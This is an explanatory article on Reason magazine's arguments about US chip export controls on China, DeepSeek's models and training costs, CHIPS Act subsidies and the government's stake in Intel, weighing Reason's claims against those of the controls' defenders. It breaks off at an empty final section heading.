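# Reason magazine on the US-China AI race, chip export controls and DeepSeek

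## Reason magazine and the chip rules it writes about

Reason is an American libertarian magazine with offices in Los Angeles and Washington, D.C. Since January 2025 its writers have argued that US limits on selling advanced computer chips to China, and the subsidies and export payments that accompany them, harm the United States more than they slow China. Companies use these chips to build and run artificial intelligence (AI), which leaders in both countries consider critical to economic strength and national security. The articles are few and short, and hard to follow without some knowledge of the chips and the rules, which have changed about a dozen times since 2022.

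### The magazine and its writers

Lanny Friedlander, a student at Boston University, started Reason in 1968 as a mimeographed publication. Reason Foundation, a nonprofit that dates from 1978 and also produces policy research, now publishes the magazine. The foundation says its income comes from donations by individuals, foundations and corporations, and from sales of its publications. The magazine has a monthly edition, a news site, podcasts and a video channel, and its circulation in 2024 was about 50,000.

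Reason calls itself the magazine of "free minds and free markets". The foundation's statement of principles lists free inquiry, individual liberty, private property, limited government, and trust in choice and competition to produce the best outcomes. For trade, this amounts to a presumption against the government telling a company whom it may sell to. In a January 2025 essay for Reason, "Cutting Off Trade Will Make the U.S. Poorer and China More Totalitarian", Johan Norberg argued that the real threat is an isolated China. A reader can therefore guess which side the magazine will take on chip controls before seeing any evidence about chips, which is a good reason to check its factual claims but doesn't make them wrong.

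Most libertarians who want a small state still want it to handle national defence, and the government justifies chip controls as defence. So a Reason writer who opposes the controls can't rely on the slogan alone, and has to argue that they fail or that their harms outweigh what they achieve.

Five writers have made most of those arguments. Reason's masthead lists Ronald Bailey as science correspondent, Peter Suderman as features editor, Liz Wolfe as an associate editor and Matthew Petti as an assistant editor. The fifth, Jack Nicastro, was an assistant editor but has left, and Reason now lists him as a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Eric Boehm, the magazine's regular trade reporter, covers economic policy, trade policy and elections.

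### What AI needs from a chip, and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training the model means adjusting those numbers repeatedly while it processes huge amounts of data, and nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed to draw images, can do thousands of these operations at once, so AI companies buy GPUs in large quantities. The industry calls the amount of calculation available to a company "compute".

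An AI chip's performance depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its calculating speed. A large training run spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave processors idle. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions, depends more on how quickly memory can feed data to the processor, so AI chips use a stacked type called high-bandwidth memory. A chip can be weak in one of these areas and strong in another, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has taken advantage of this in the versions it designed for China.

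Nvidia and its rival AMD are American companies that design chips and have other companies make them. The most important factories are in Taiwan and belong to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). South Korean firms make much of the high-bandwidth memory, and Dutch and Japanese firms supply some of the machines that every advanced factory needs. The Chinese company Huawei designs its own line of AI chips, called Ascend.

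An Nvidia chip can thus travel from Taiwan to a customer in China without entering the United States, but US law can still apply to it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), that authority covers the first export from the United States, any later re-export and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content.

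A second legal device, the foreign direct product rule, goes further. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, claim jurisdiction over a product made with American technology, software or equipment, even if the product contains no American parts. BIS applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced computing in 2022. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools and design software, so the rule can reach nearly every modern AI chip.

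A control is usually a licence requirement. The seller applies to BIS, and the outcome depends on the review policy for the product and the destination. A "presumption of denial" works as a ban in nearly every case. "Case-by-case review" means that BIS may approve the sale if the seller meets its conditions. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign firms, and selling them listed goods requires a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how a firm can get around that list by moving staff and technology into a company that BIS has not named. Huawei sold its Honor business in 2020 and reportedly transferred research teams to it. Honor then went back to dealing with American suppliers.

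The other way around the rules was to rent computing power. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that US controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in a country where its owner could not have shipped the chips.

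### The H100 and its relatives

Four Nvidia chips come up repeatedly in the dispute. In October 2022, BIS placed the full-strength H100 and the older A100 under export controls.

The H800 was Nvidia's first way around that decision. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high calculating speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept the speed but cut the links to 400 gigabytes a second, just under the threshold, and the H800 was still a strong chip for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s for its language model. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the test to use a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which brought the H800 under the controls too.

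Nvidia then designed the H20. This time it had to give up calculating speed, so it cut the number of processing cores but kept fast high-bandwidth memory. The H20 is much worse than an H100 for training but well suited to inference. Calling it "weakened" is accurate, but how much that matters depends on what the buyer wants to use it for.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, but not the H200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it was Nvidia's second-best AI chip when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell it to Chinese customers. AMD's MI308 is in the same class as the H20, and its MI325X is in the same class as the H200. BIS has generally treated the chips in each class alike.

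### US policy from 2022 to 2026

The first Trump administration mostly restricted specific Chinese firms. The Biden administration shifted to restricting whole classes of technology for all of China, and the second Trump administration has alternately tightened and loosened the restrictions.

| Date | US action |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell China the A100, the H100 and advanced chipmaking equipment |
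| October 2023 | BIS extends the controls to the A800 and H800 and to Chinese-owned firms in other countries |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 firms to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and some models |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales to China |
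| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule and will not enforce it |
| July 2025 | The administration reverses itself and allows H20 sales |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD agree to pay the government 15 percent of their China sales of these chips |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China for a 25 percent payment |
| January 2026 | BIS opens H200-class chips to case-by-case review; Trump puts a 25 percent tariff on them |
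| May 2026 | BIS confirms that sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad still need a licence |
| June 2026 | The US government issues an order on models made by Anthropic, an American AI company |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms |

The Congressional Research Service's timeline dates the H20 control to May 2025, but the Nvidia securities filing it cites is from April. The end of the diffusion rule took even longer than the table suggests. BIS had given companies 120 days from publication to comply, and it dropped enforcement on 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Companies were unsure which older requirements had survived, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes the guidance that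 BIS issued in May 2026 to clarify one of them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still needed a licence, as it had since November 2023.

The H200 decision came with conditions, set out in a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of a product that it ships to American customers, and it must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are shipped. The rule still clearly relaxed the controls, because BIS had previously reviewed H200 sales under a presumption of denial.

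The November 2026 rule went the other way. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November in a press release, calling the products "super intelligence" chips and stating that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect four days later as an interim final rule, which binds companies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it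 handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that link their facilities into one system have to count them together, and those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on to China. American-owned buyers there are exempt, but the seller must report the transactions. The rule also formally removes most of the diffusion rule. BIS asserts in the new rule that some earlier rental arrangements were already unlawful, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

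### What the government says the controls are for

The 2018 act sets the legal standard by allowing the president to restrict exports that could "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country". The government has a longer list of aims for its chip controls. The Congressional Research Service, drawing on official statements since 2018, reports two direct ones: to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and to curtail its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them. These aims reflect a worry about what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, its policy of putting commercial technology to military use. If a Chinese cloud company and the Chinese army can use the same hardware, a rule that bans only military sales is easy to evade.

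Officials have also said that they want to preserve the American lead in chips and AI, and to slow China's effort to build a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. That effort predates the controls, although they may well have made it more urgent. In 2014, China adopted a national plan to be among the world's leaders in every part of the chip industry by 2030.

Both administrations have also said they want other countries to adopt American technology, an aim that partly conflicts with the others. BIS described the diffusion rule as a way to build "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted exports of the complete American package of hardware, models and software to allied countries, and the press release for the November 2026 rule again endorses global adoption for legitimate commercial purposes.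 A licence requirement for Malaysia or Brazil may keep chips out of Chinese hands, but it also gives buyers in those countries a reason to look at other suppliers.

Reason's writers do not always accept the official account. In Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026), Petti wrote that the November restrictions were "ostensibly" meant to stop the training of Chinese models in data centres outside China. Still, the fairest way to judge whether the controls work is by the government's own terms, which are more modest than much of the public argument. Officials use the verbs "restrict", "curtail" and "slow", so a capable Chinese model does not by itself show that the controls have failed. Without them, China might have had a better model, or had it sooner. But the government has not put a number on "slow" in any of these statements, either as months of delay or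 as a ratio of American to Chinese compute, so it is hard to prove whether the policy has succeeded or failed.

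## DeepSeek and the question whether chip controls work

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in May 2023, seven months after the first US controls on AI chips. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's rival model, o1. Anyone could download R1, and according to Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), using it cost a 27th as much as using o1. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. Some observers who had expected the controls to leave Chinese companies far behind by then began to ask whether the policy had failed.

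### What Reason's writers made of it

Reason ran three articles on DeepSeek in late January, and only Nicastro's made a real case against the chip controls. Nicastro argued that by denying DeepSeek the best chips, the controls had pushed its engineers to learn how to get more out of the ones they had. But Nicastro also conceded that the controls had slowed China, which is one of the government's stated aims, so the case against them has to rest on their drawbacks.

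Bailey (2025), in *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?*, accepted that the controls had forced DeepSeek to optimise but drew no policy conclusion. The investor Marc Andreessen had compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. Andrew Mayne, formerly of OpenAI, preferred a comparison with Buran, the Soviet copy of the American space shuttle. Bailey did not choose between the two comparisons and expected an answer well before 2030. At the end of the article, Bailey disclosed small holdings in Microsoft and Nvidia, whose shares had both fallen that morning.

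Bailey also raised the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource when greater efficiency makes each use cheaper. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts the same for GPUs. If it is right, DeepSeek's efficiency gains made chips more valuable. That strengthens the case against controls, because Nvidia loses more by giving up Chinese buyers, but also the case for them, because China loses more by going without Nvidia's chips.

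Wolfe's morning news round-up, *Chinese AI Enters the Chat* (2025), mostly stressed how little anyone knew. Wolfe quoted a post in which the defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey called the reported $5 million training cost "bogus" and accused a Chinese hedge fund of promoting it to hurt American firms.

### What slow links cost DeepSeek

Nicastro's engineering evidence concerns V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of it consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes layers with 256 experts, eight of which process any given token, plus one more that processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, about 5.5 percent, which saves a great deal of calculation.

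The design also creates a lot of traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to the right ones and the results have to come back. Without countermeasures, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. The engineers limited each token to four servers and scheduled the work so that a chip could send data for one task while calculating another. They also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication.

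Twenty of 132 is 15 percent, which across DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s is equivalent to about 310 chips doing no training arithmetic. The engineers wrote that this arrangement limits throughput, and they asked chipmakers for hardware that would handle the communication instead. Communication did use up computing capacity, but clever software kept the loss manageable, which fits both halves of Nicastro's position.

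It is harder to show that the controls caused DeepSeek's clever engineering. Its engineers cite mixture-of-experts research from 2017 and 2021, before the first chip controls in 2022. The slowest part of their cluster was the network between servers, which ran at less than a third of the speed of the links inside each server. Nvidia had slowed the links inside the servers to comply with the rules, so a lab with full-strength H100s would still have had to manage much of the same traffic between servers.

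### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek's engineers calculated the famous figure by multiplying the total hours that H800s spent on V3's final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. CTV News reported that the January 2025 version of the R1 paper did not include R1's own cost, and that DeepSeek first gave an estimate when the journal Nature published the paper that September. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also assumes a rental price of $2 an hour.

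| Training stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1: all further training | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

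The number in the January headlines was therefore for V3, not R1, the model that had caused the alarm. Adding R1's cost changes the number very little, but the omissions matter more. The V3 engineers say they left out earlier research and trial runs, and the R1 total excludes early experiments on A100s. Neither figure covers buying the chips, building a data centre or paying staff, which is why Ball calls the V3 figure a marginal cost. The V3 figure also depends on an assumed rental price for the chips. At $3 an hour, it would have been $8.4 million.

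Luckey still goes too far in calling the figure "bogus." The hours are consistent with the engineers' description of a cluster of 2,048 chips running for a little under two months. But the figure can't show that a newcomer could have built R1 for $6 million.

DeepSeek may also have trained its models on the output of American ones. An unnamed AI insider told Bailey that some of the training data seemed to have come directly from other models, and Ball notes that V3 often identified itself as a product of OpenAI. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, is much cheaper than starting from scratch. If DeepSeek did this, it saved money partly by relying on computing that someone else had paid for, and chip controls don't prevent distillation.

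### The defenders' reply

In the spring of 2025, Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* argued that banning sales of powerful GPUs to China had not stopped DeepSeek from developing R1. But the ban did not cover the H800 at first. Ball, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, attributes this gap to a flaw in the 2022 rules and considers the H800 very close to an H100. If the two chips are that similar, Bailey was wrong to describe DeepSeek's hardware as "much less capable".

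Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim develop the point in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). They write that the Commerce Department noticed its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to fix it. If it had moved faster, DeepSeek would have had to rely on H20s, whose computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's. DeepSeek also had access to 10,000 A100s acquired before the controls began. V3 and R1 are therefore poor tests of what a Chinese lab can do under controls that work.

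Lin and Heim also quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint. Liang had an interest in seeing the embargo lifted, but his remark is still hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity helped DeepSeek.

Lin and Heim report that better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years. At that rate, the same result takes an eighth as much computing after two years, with or without export controls. Scarce compute also means fewer experiments, and so fewer chances to find the next improvement. If scarcity produced better research, they add, startups with few chips would lead AI. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls helped China overall, but Nicastro's narrower claim that they pushed one company's engineers towards a particular kind of efficiency could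 still be true.

Defenders also deny that the controls were meant to stop a single good model. The Center for a New American Security's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) calls them a "speed bump", not a wall. Ball thinks they are meant to deny China a large computing ecosystem, because the economic and military benefits come from running models for millions of people, which takes far more chips than training one.

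The weak point in this defence is that it often appeals to rules the government hadn't yet written. The H800 stayed legal for a year. News of planned controls on high-bandwidth memory came out in July 2024, five months before they took effect, and Chinese buyers stockpiled. TSMC made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled AI chip dies for Huawei. These examples all come from Lin and Heim, who also describe BIS, the agency that would have to run the "smarter" controls they want, as chronically underfunded and understaffed. A libertarian could fairly reply that export controls usually have these problems.

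### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

Reason also argues that the controls shrink the market for American chips, an argument that doesn't depend on DeepSeek. Nicastro made it in two 2025 articles about the diffusion rule. The one published before the May compliance date quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who said that companies that lose foreign revenue have less to spend on research and eventually fall behind. The rule set limits for about 150 countries, including India and Brazil. It also covered the weights of closed models above a compute threshold that no model had yet reached.

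This argument is strongest for countries outside the US-China rivalry. Even Ball, who supports controls on China, warned that the rule might make Chinese hardware more attractive to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. Lin and Heim defended the rule as a way to stop smuggling and deal with Chinese-run data centres abroad. Companies never had to comply with it, so no one can measure what it would have done.

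On China itself, Reason's *Trump Will Let Nvidia Sell Chips to China*, from December 2025, adds that if Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, their money goes to Chinese chipmakers, who use it to improve. The same article reports that demand for advanced chips exceeds supply and that Nvidia's best products have no substitute in China. Both facts weaken the argument, at least in the short run.

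The best figure for the cost of the chip controls comes from Federal Reserve researchers, who found that the controls had cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, as reported in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026). They also found that Chinese firms were turning to suppliers outside the United States, including Chinese ones. These findings support Reason on both the loss and the substitution. But market value reflects what investors expect companies to earn, so a fall of $150 billion doesn't mean that companies cut research by that amount. For comparison, Nvidia alone was worth about $4 trillion by the autumn of 2025.

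The usual reply is that Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. If every chip has a buyer, losing China lowers the price Nvidia can charge but not the number it sells. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this for the short run. Over a longer period, they argue, companies decide how much to invest based on the size of the market they expect, and there is very strong economic evidence that larger markets lead to more research. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but the $150 billion figure doesn't show whether it is large for a company with more orders than it can fill.

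Bloomfield and Gordon agree with much of Reason's analysis of the problem but recommend stricter controls, with tax credits to compensate the companies affected. Reason opposes industrial policy and may consider these measures worse than the problem they are meant to solve.

A bigger problem for the lost-market argument is that the United States can't restore sales that China blocks. Reason quotes Financial Times reporting that China barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips after the August 2025 export deal, and that in December it was preparing to limit access to the H200 as well. Reason presents the first ban as a response to American measures, and US policy may well have hardened China's position. But China's 2014 chip plan came before those measures, and CNAS argues that Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia long before the United States restricted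 its exports.

### Huawei's lag

If the controls were building up a strong Chinese rival to Nvidia, it would show in Huawei's plans and output. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire compared the two companies' published plans. Huawei's best chip roughly matched Nvidia's three-year-old H100 on paper, and Huawei didn't plan to improve on it until late 2027. Nvidia's chip for that year would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips to several million, and McGuire favoured the low end. Nvidia expected to make about 5 million.

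McGuire helped run the policy and has reason to think it works. The interview's comparison of Huawei with its own past is more persuasive. In 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei's next chip was substantially worse.

This is good evidence for controls on chipmaking, but much weaker evidence for the controls Reason mostly writes about, which stop Nvidia from selling finished chips. A government could keep Huawei from using TSMC and buying advanced machinery while still letting Nvidia sell to China. But Huawei's trouble weakens the substitution argument, because extra revenue is of limited use to a chipmaker that can't buy the machines it needs.

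Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, projects how different policies would affect the ratio of computing power in the United States to that available to Chinese firms. Under a looser, deal-making approach, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. Under strict enforcement, it reaches 12 in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese production grows slowly or falls to 5 if it grows quickly.

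Much of the dispute between Reason and the defenders is over how to read those numbers. If China's factories will grow at the same rate with or without strict controls, the controls always leave the United States further ahead, at 17 instead of 5 if growth is slow and 5 instead of 3 if it is fast. But if Reason is right that the controls themselves turn slow growth into fast growth, the figure for 2030 is 5 either way, and the United States has given up years of sales for an extra lead that is gone by then. The record so far favours the defenders, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway and a lack of machinery seems to limit Huawei more than a lack of money. That could change by 2030 if China learns to build the machines.

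### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese companies haven't had to wait for Huawei, because they could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Bloomfield and Gordon write that leading Chinese AI companies have used billions of dollars' worth of these chips through the cloud, and that scrapping the diffusion rule helped them do so. Reason had wanted that rule gone, so this is a drawback of the policy it preferred. Rhodium Group argues that any coherent policy must first stop both smuggling and unregulated remote access. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, on the Entity List with six other firms from Southeast Asia.

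Reason can point out that a control with such a large gap burdened American companies without keeping the chips from Chinese developers. Defenders of the controls can answer that Chinese companies wouldn't go to this trouble if domestic chips were good enough. BIS aimed its November 2026 rule at the rental route. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to handle advanced chips from designers that BIS hasn't approved, the route Huawei used to get its dies from TSMC.

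### A gap of about three months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score as an open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, about half the 130 days for R1 at its release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

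Other measures are less favorable to China. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which doesn't fit Raschka's trend. All three sources compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

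Even the longest of these estimates is less than a year, after four years of controls. That supports Reason's case against anyone who promised that the controls would keep Chinese models well behind. It is weaker evidence that the controls failed to meet the government's more modest aims, because Chinese developers did some of their catching up on American chips. Benchmark scores also do not measure how many people a company can serve, which is where Ball expected the shortage to have its effect. Chinese models trained in 2027 will be a better test if BIS can enforce its new rule on rented chips.

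## Subsidies, tariffs and payments for export licences

While the US government was restricting chip sales to China, it was also paying companies to make more chips at home. The Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors (CHIPS) and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $52 billion for chip factories and research. The second Trump administration turned part of that money into shares in Intel and began charging Nvidia and AMD for permission to sell to China. Reason has objected to the subsidies, the shares and the charges because it worries about the government investing in an industry it also regulates. This argument depends much less on what Chinese engineers can do than its case against export controls does.

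### Grants for chip factories

In December 2025, Suderman argued in Reason's *Trump Slammed Biden's $52 Billion CHIPS Act* that early grants went largely to factories that companies were already developing and would have built anyway, or to projects of doubtful economic value that they might never finish.

TSMC's factories in Arizona are a partial test. TSMC committed $12 billion there in 2020, two years before the act. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that defended the law in 2024, the company raised this to $40 billion after Congress passed the act. The commitment rose to $65 billion in 2024, once the government had confirmed $6.6 billion in grants, $5 billion in loans and tax credits on construction. So TSMC was already coming, but with a much smaller project. It is harder to say how much of the increase the subsidies caused, because demand for AI chips took off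 in the same years. American Compass also believes TSMC made its first commitment partly because it expected federal money.

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute accepted in August 2024 that the law appeared to have encouraged chipmakers to build in the United States, which is more than Suderman allows. But Lincicome noted that companies were spending heavily on buildings and much less on the machines inside them. TSMC's first Arizona factory was due to make 4-nanometre chips at 20,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips). In Taiwan the company was already making 100,000 wafers a month of next-generation chips, reportedly at much lower cost.

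American Compass wants to judge the law by the industry's standing at the end of the decade. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, expected the United States to make about 20 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030, up from none in 2024. American Compass also complains that critics object whether chipmakers are strong or weak. In 2022 they said chipmakers were too profitable to need help, and in 2024 they said Intel was too weak to deserve it. Suderman's version of the criticism avoids that contradiction, since subsidies can be unnecessary for some factories and unwise for others. But it leaves out the factories the law was meant to support, which are useful but would not be built without a subsidy.

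National defence is the main reason to think such factories exist. A company deciding where to build has little reason to consider the harm a war over Taiwan would do to everyone else. Lincicome, a critic of the CHIPS Act, would accept subsidies or long-term contracts for chips that the military needs, if the programme had strict limits on time and cost. Lincicome's example was Secure Enclave, under which Intel is to make chips for secret military uses in a separate part of its factories. A year later, the Trump administration made that programme part of its Intel deal.

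### How Intel's grants became shares

Suderman wrote that Intel was due $11 billion, had received more than $5 billion by late summer 2025, and would get the remaining roughly $6 billion in exchange for shares. The total is right, but Intel announced on 22 August 2025 that it had received only $2.2 billion. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors that US securities law requires after a major event, gives the rest of the terms.

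| Federal money for Intel | Amount | Before the deal | Under the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants for commercial factories, first part | $2.2 billion | Paid | Government gives up its rights to reclaim the money or share profits |
| Grants for commercial factories, remainder | $5.7 billion | Unpaid | Paid at once, for 274.6 million shares |
| Secure Enclave | $3.2 billion | Awarded | Paid as Intel meets the programme's terms, for 158.7 million shares held in escrow |
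| **Total** | **$11.1 billion** | | **433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of Intel** |

Intel received the $5.7 billion on 27 August as part of the deal, and Suderman may have counted it as money Intel already had. The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price at the time. If Intel never earns some of the Secure Enclave money, the government still gets half of the shares set aside for that money, without paying for them.

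Suderman's more important claim is that the deal freed Intel from any obligation to finish its new American factories. A second notice, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, largely supports this. The Commerce Department dropped the construction milestones that Intel had to reach before each payment. It also dropped its workforce rules and its claim to a share of the cash from successful projects. Intel still may not spend the grants on dividends, share buybacks or foreign factories, and it faces limits on expanding in certain countries and on joint research with certain foreign entities. These rules don't require Intel to complete a factory, but the department may be able to demand repayment if Intel breaks them.

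In return for dropping the milestones, the department had Intel certify that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects. That is about as much as the two commercial grants combined, so the government can fairly say that Intel had spent as much as it was going to receive. But it is only about 8 percent of the more than $100 billion that Intel says its whole American expansion will cost, and far less than it needs to finish the factories.

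### Who took the risk

Suderman argued that the deal left taxpayers with a shareholder's risks. Whether those risks were new depends on what the government would otherwise have done with the money. If it would have paid Intel anyway, getting shares too was probably a gain, even after giving up the profit-sharing, because grants aren't repaid. If it would have withheld the $5.7 billion because Intel was behind schedule, the deal risked money the government could have kept. Suderman's criticism assumes something like the second case, but the article concedes that nobody knows whether the government would have used its power to reclaim the grants.

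President Trump took the opposite view and boasted that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, largely agrees, and alleges in a lawsuit that Intel's board gave in to extortion. He filed the case in federal court in Delaware on 10 April 2026, according to the docket, Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026).

Court papers that became public in November support part of that account. According to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), the administration had paused Intel's unpaid grants by March 2025. In August, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China, then met him at the White House on 11 August. About a week later, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, made the offer. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes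 Intel's notes of a call in which Shapiro warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He acknowledged that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict. The board's minutes record that the directors found the terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. The court is due to hear the case on 10 December.

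These papers weaken Suderman's claim that this was a good deal for Intel at the taxpayer's expense, which he based on a rise in Intel's share price when the news came out. But they strengthen the wider libertarian objection. Shapiro also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The department that employed Shapiro now holds Intel's shares, and through BIS it also decides which chips Nvidia and AMD may export. The government has no seat on Intel's board and must usually vote as the board recommends, but it hardly needs a seat when it has that much power over Intel's competitors and customers. Intel, which made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue abroad, warned investors that foreign governments might treat it differently with Washington as a major shareholder.

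### Ben Thompson's case for the stake

The technology analyst Ben Thompson agreed with the critics about almost every drawback but still supported the stake. In Stratechery's *U.S. Intel*, Thompson calls it "the least bad option" and complains that Lincicome's attack on the deal didn't address Taiwan. The factories of TSMC and its South Korean rival Samsung are within easy reach of Chinese missiles. Intel is the only American company still trying to make the most advanced chips, and Thompson thinks no start-up could replace it if it stopped. A newcomer would need decades of experience and hundreds of billions of dollars, and would then have to win customers from TSMC.

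Intel has the same trouble winning customers. Tan had said that Intel's own products would not sell enough to pay for its next manufacturing process, 14A, and that he would invest in it only if an outside customer signed up. But designing a chip for a particular process is slow and expensive, and no customer will do it for a process that Intel might abandon. Thompson argues that a government with its own money in Intel has implicitly promised that the factories will stay open. He admits that there is "a very good chance this won't work", and that the government could support demand for Intel's factories without owning shares.

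This is a serious argument for helping Intel, but it fits the actual deal less well. The contract discourages Intel from selling its factories by letting the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent within five years. At late November's share price, that would be worth about $9 billion to the government, at the expense of other shareholders. But the government gains no such right if Intel keeps the business and stops investing in it, which is the outcome that the customers Thompson describes fear. The milestones that the Commerce Department dropped were a more direct promise to build.

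### Intel in late 2026

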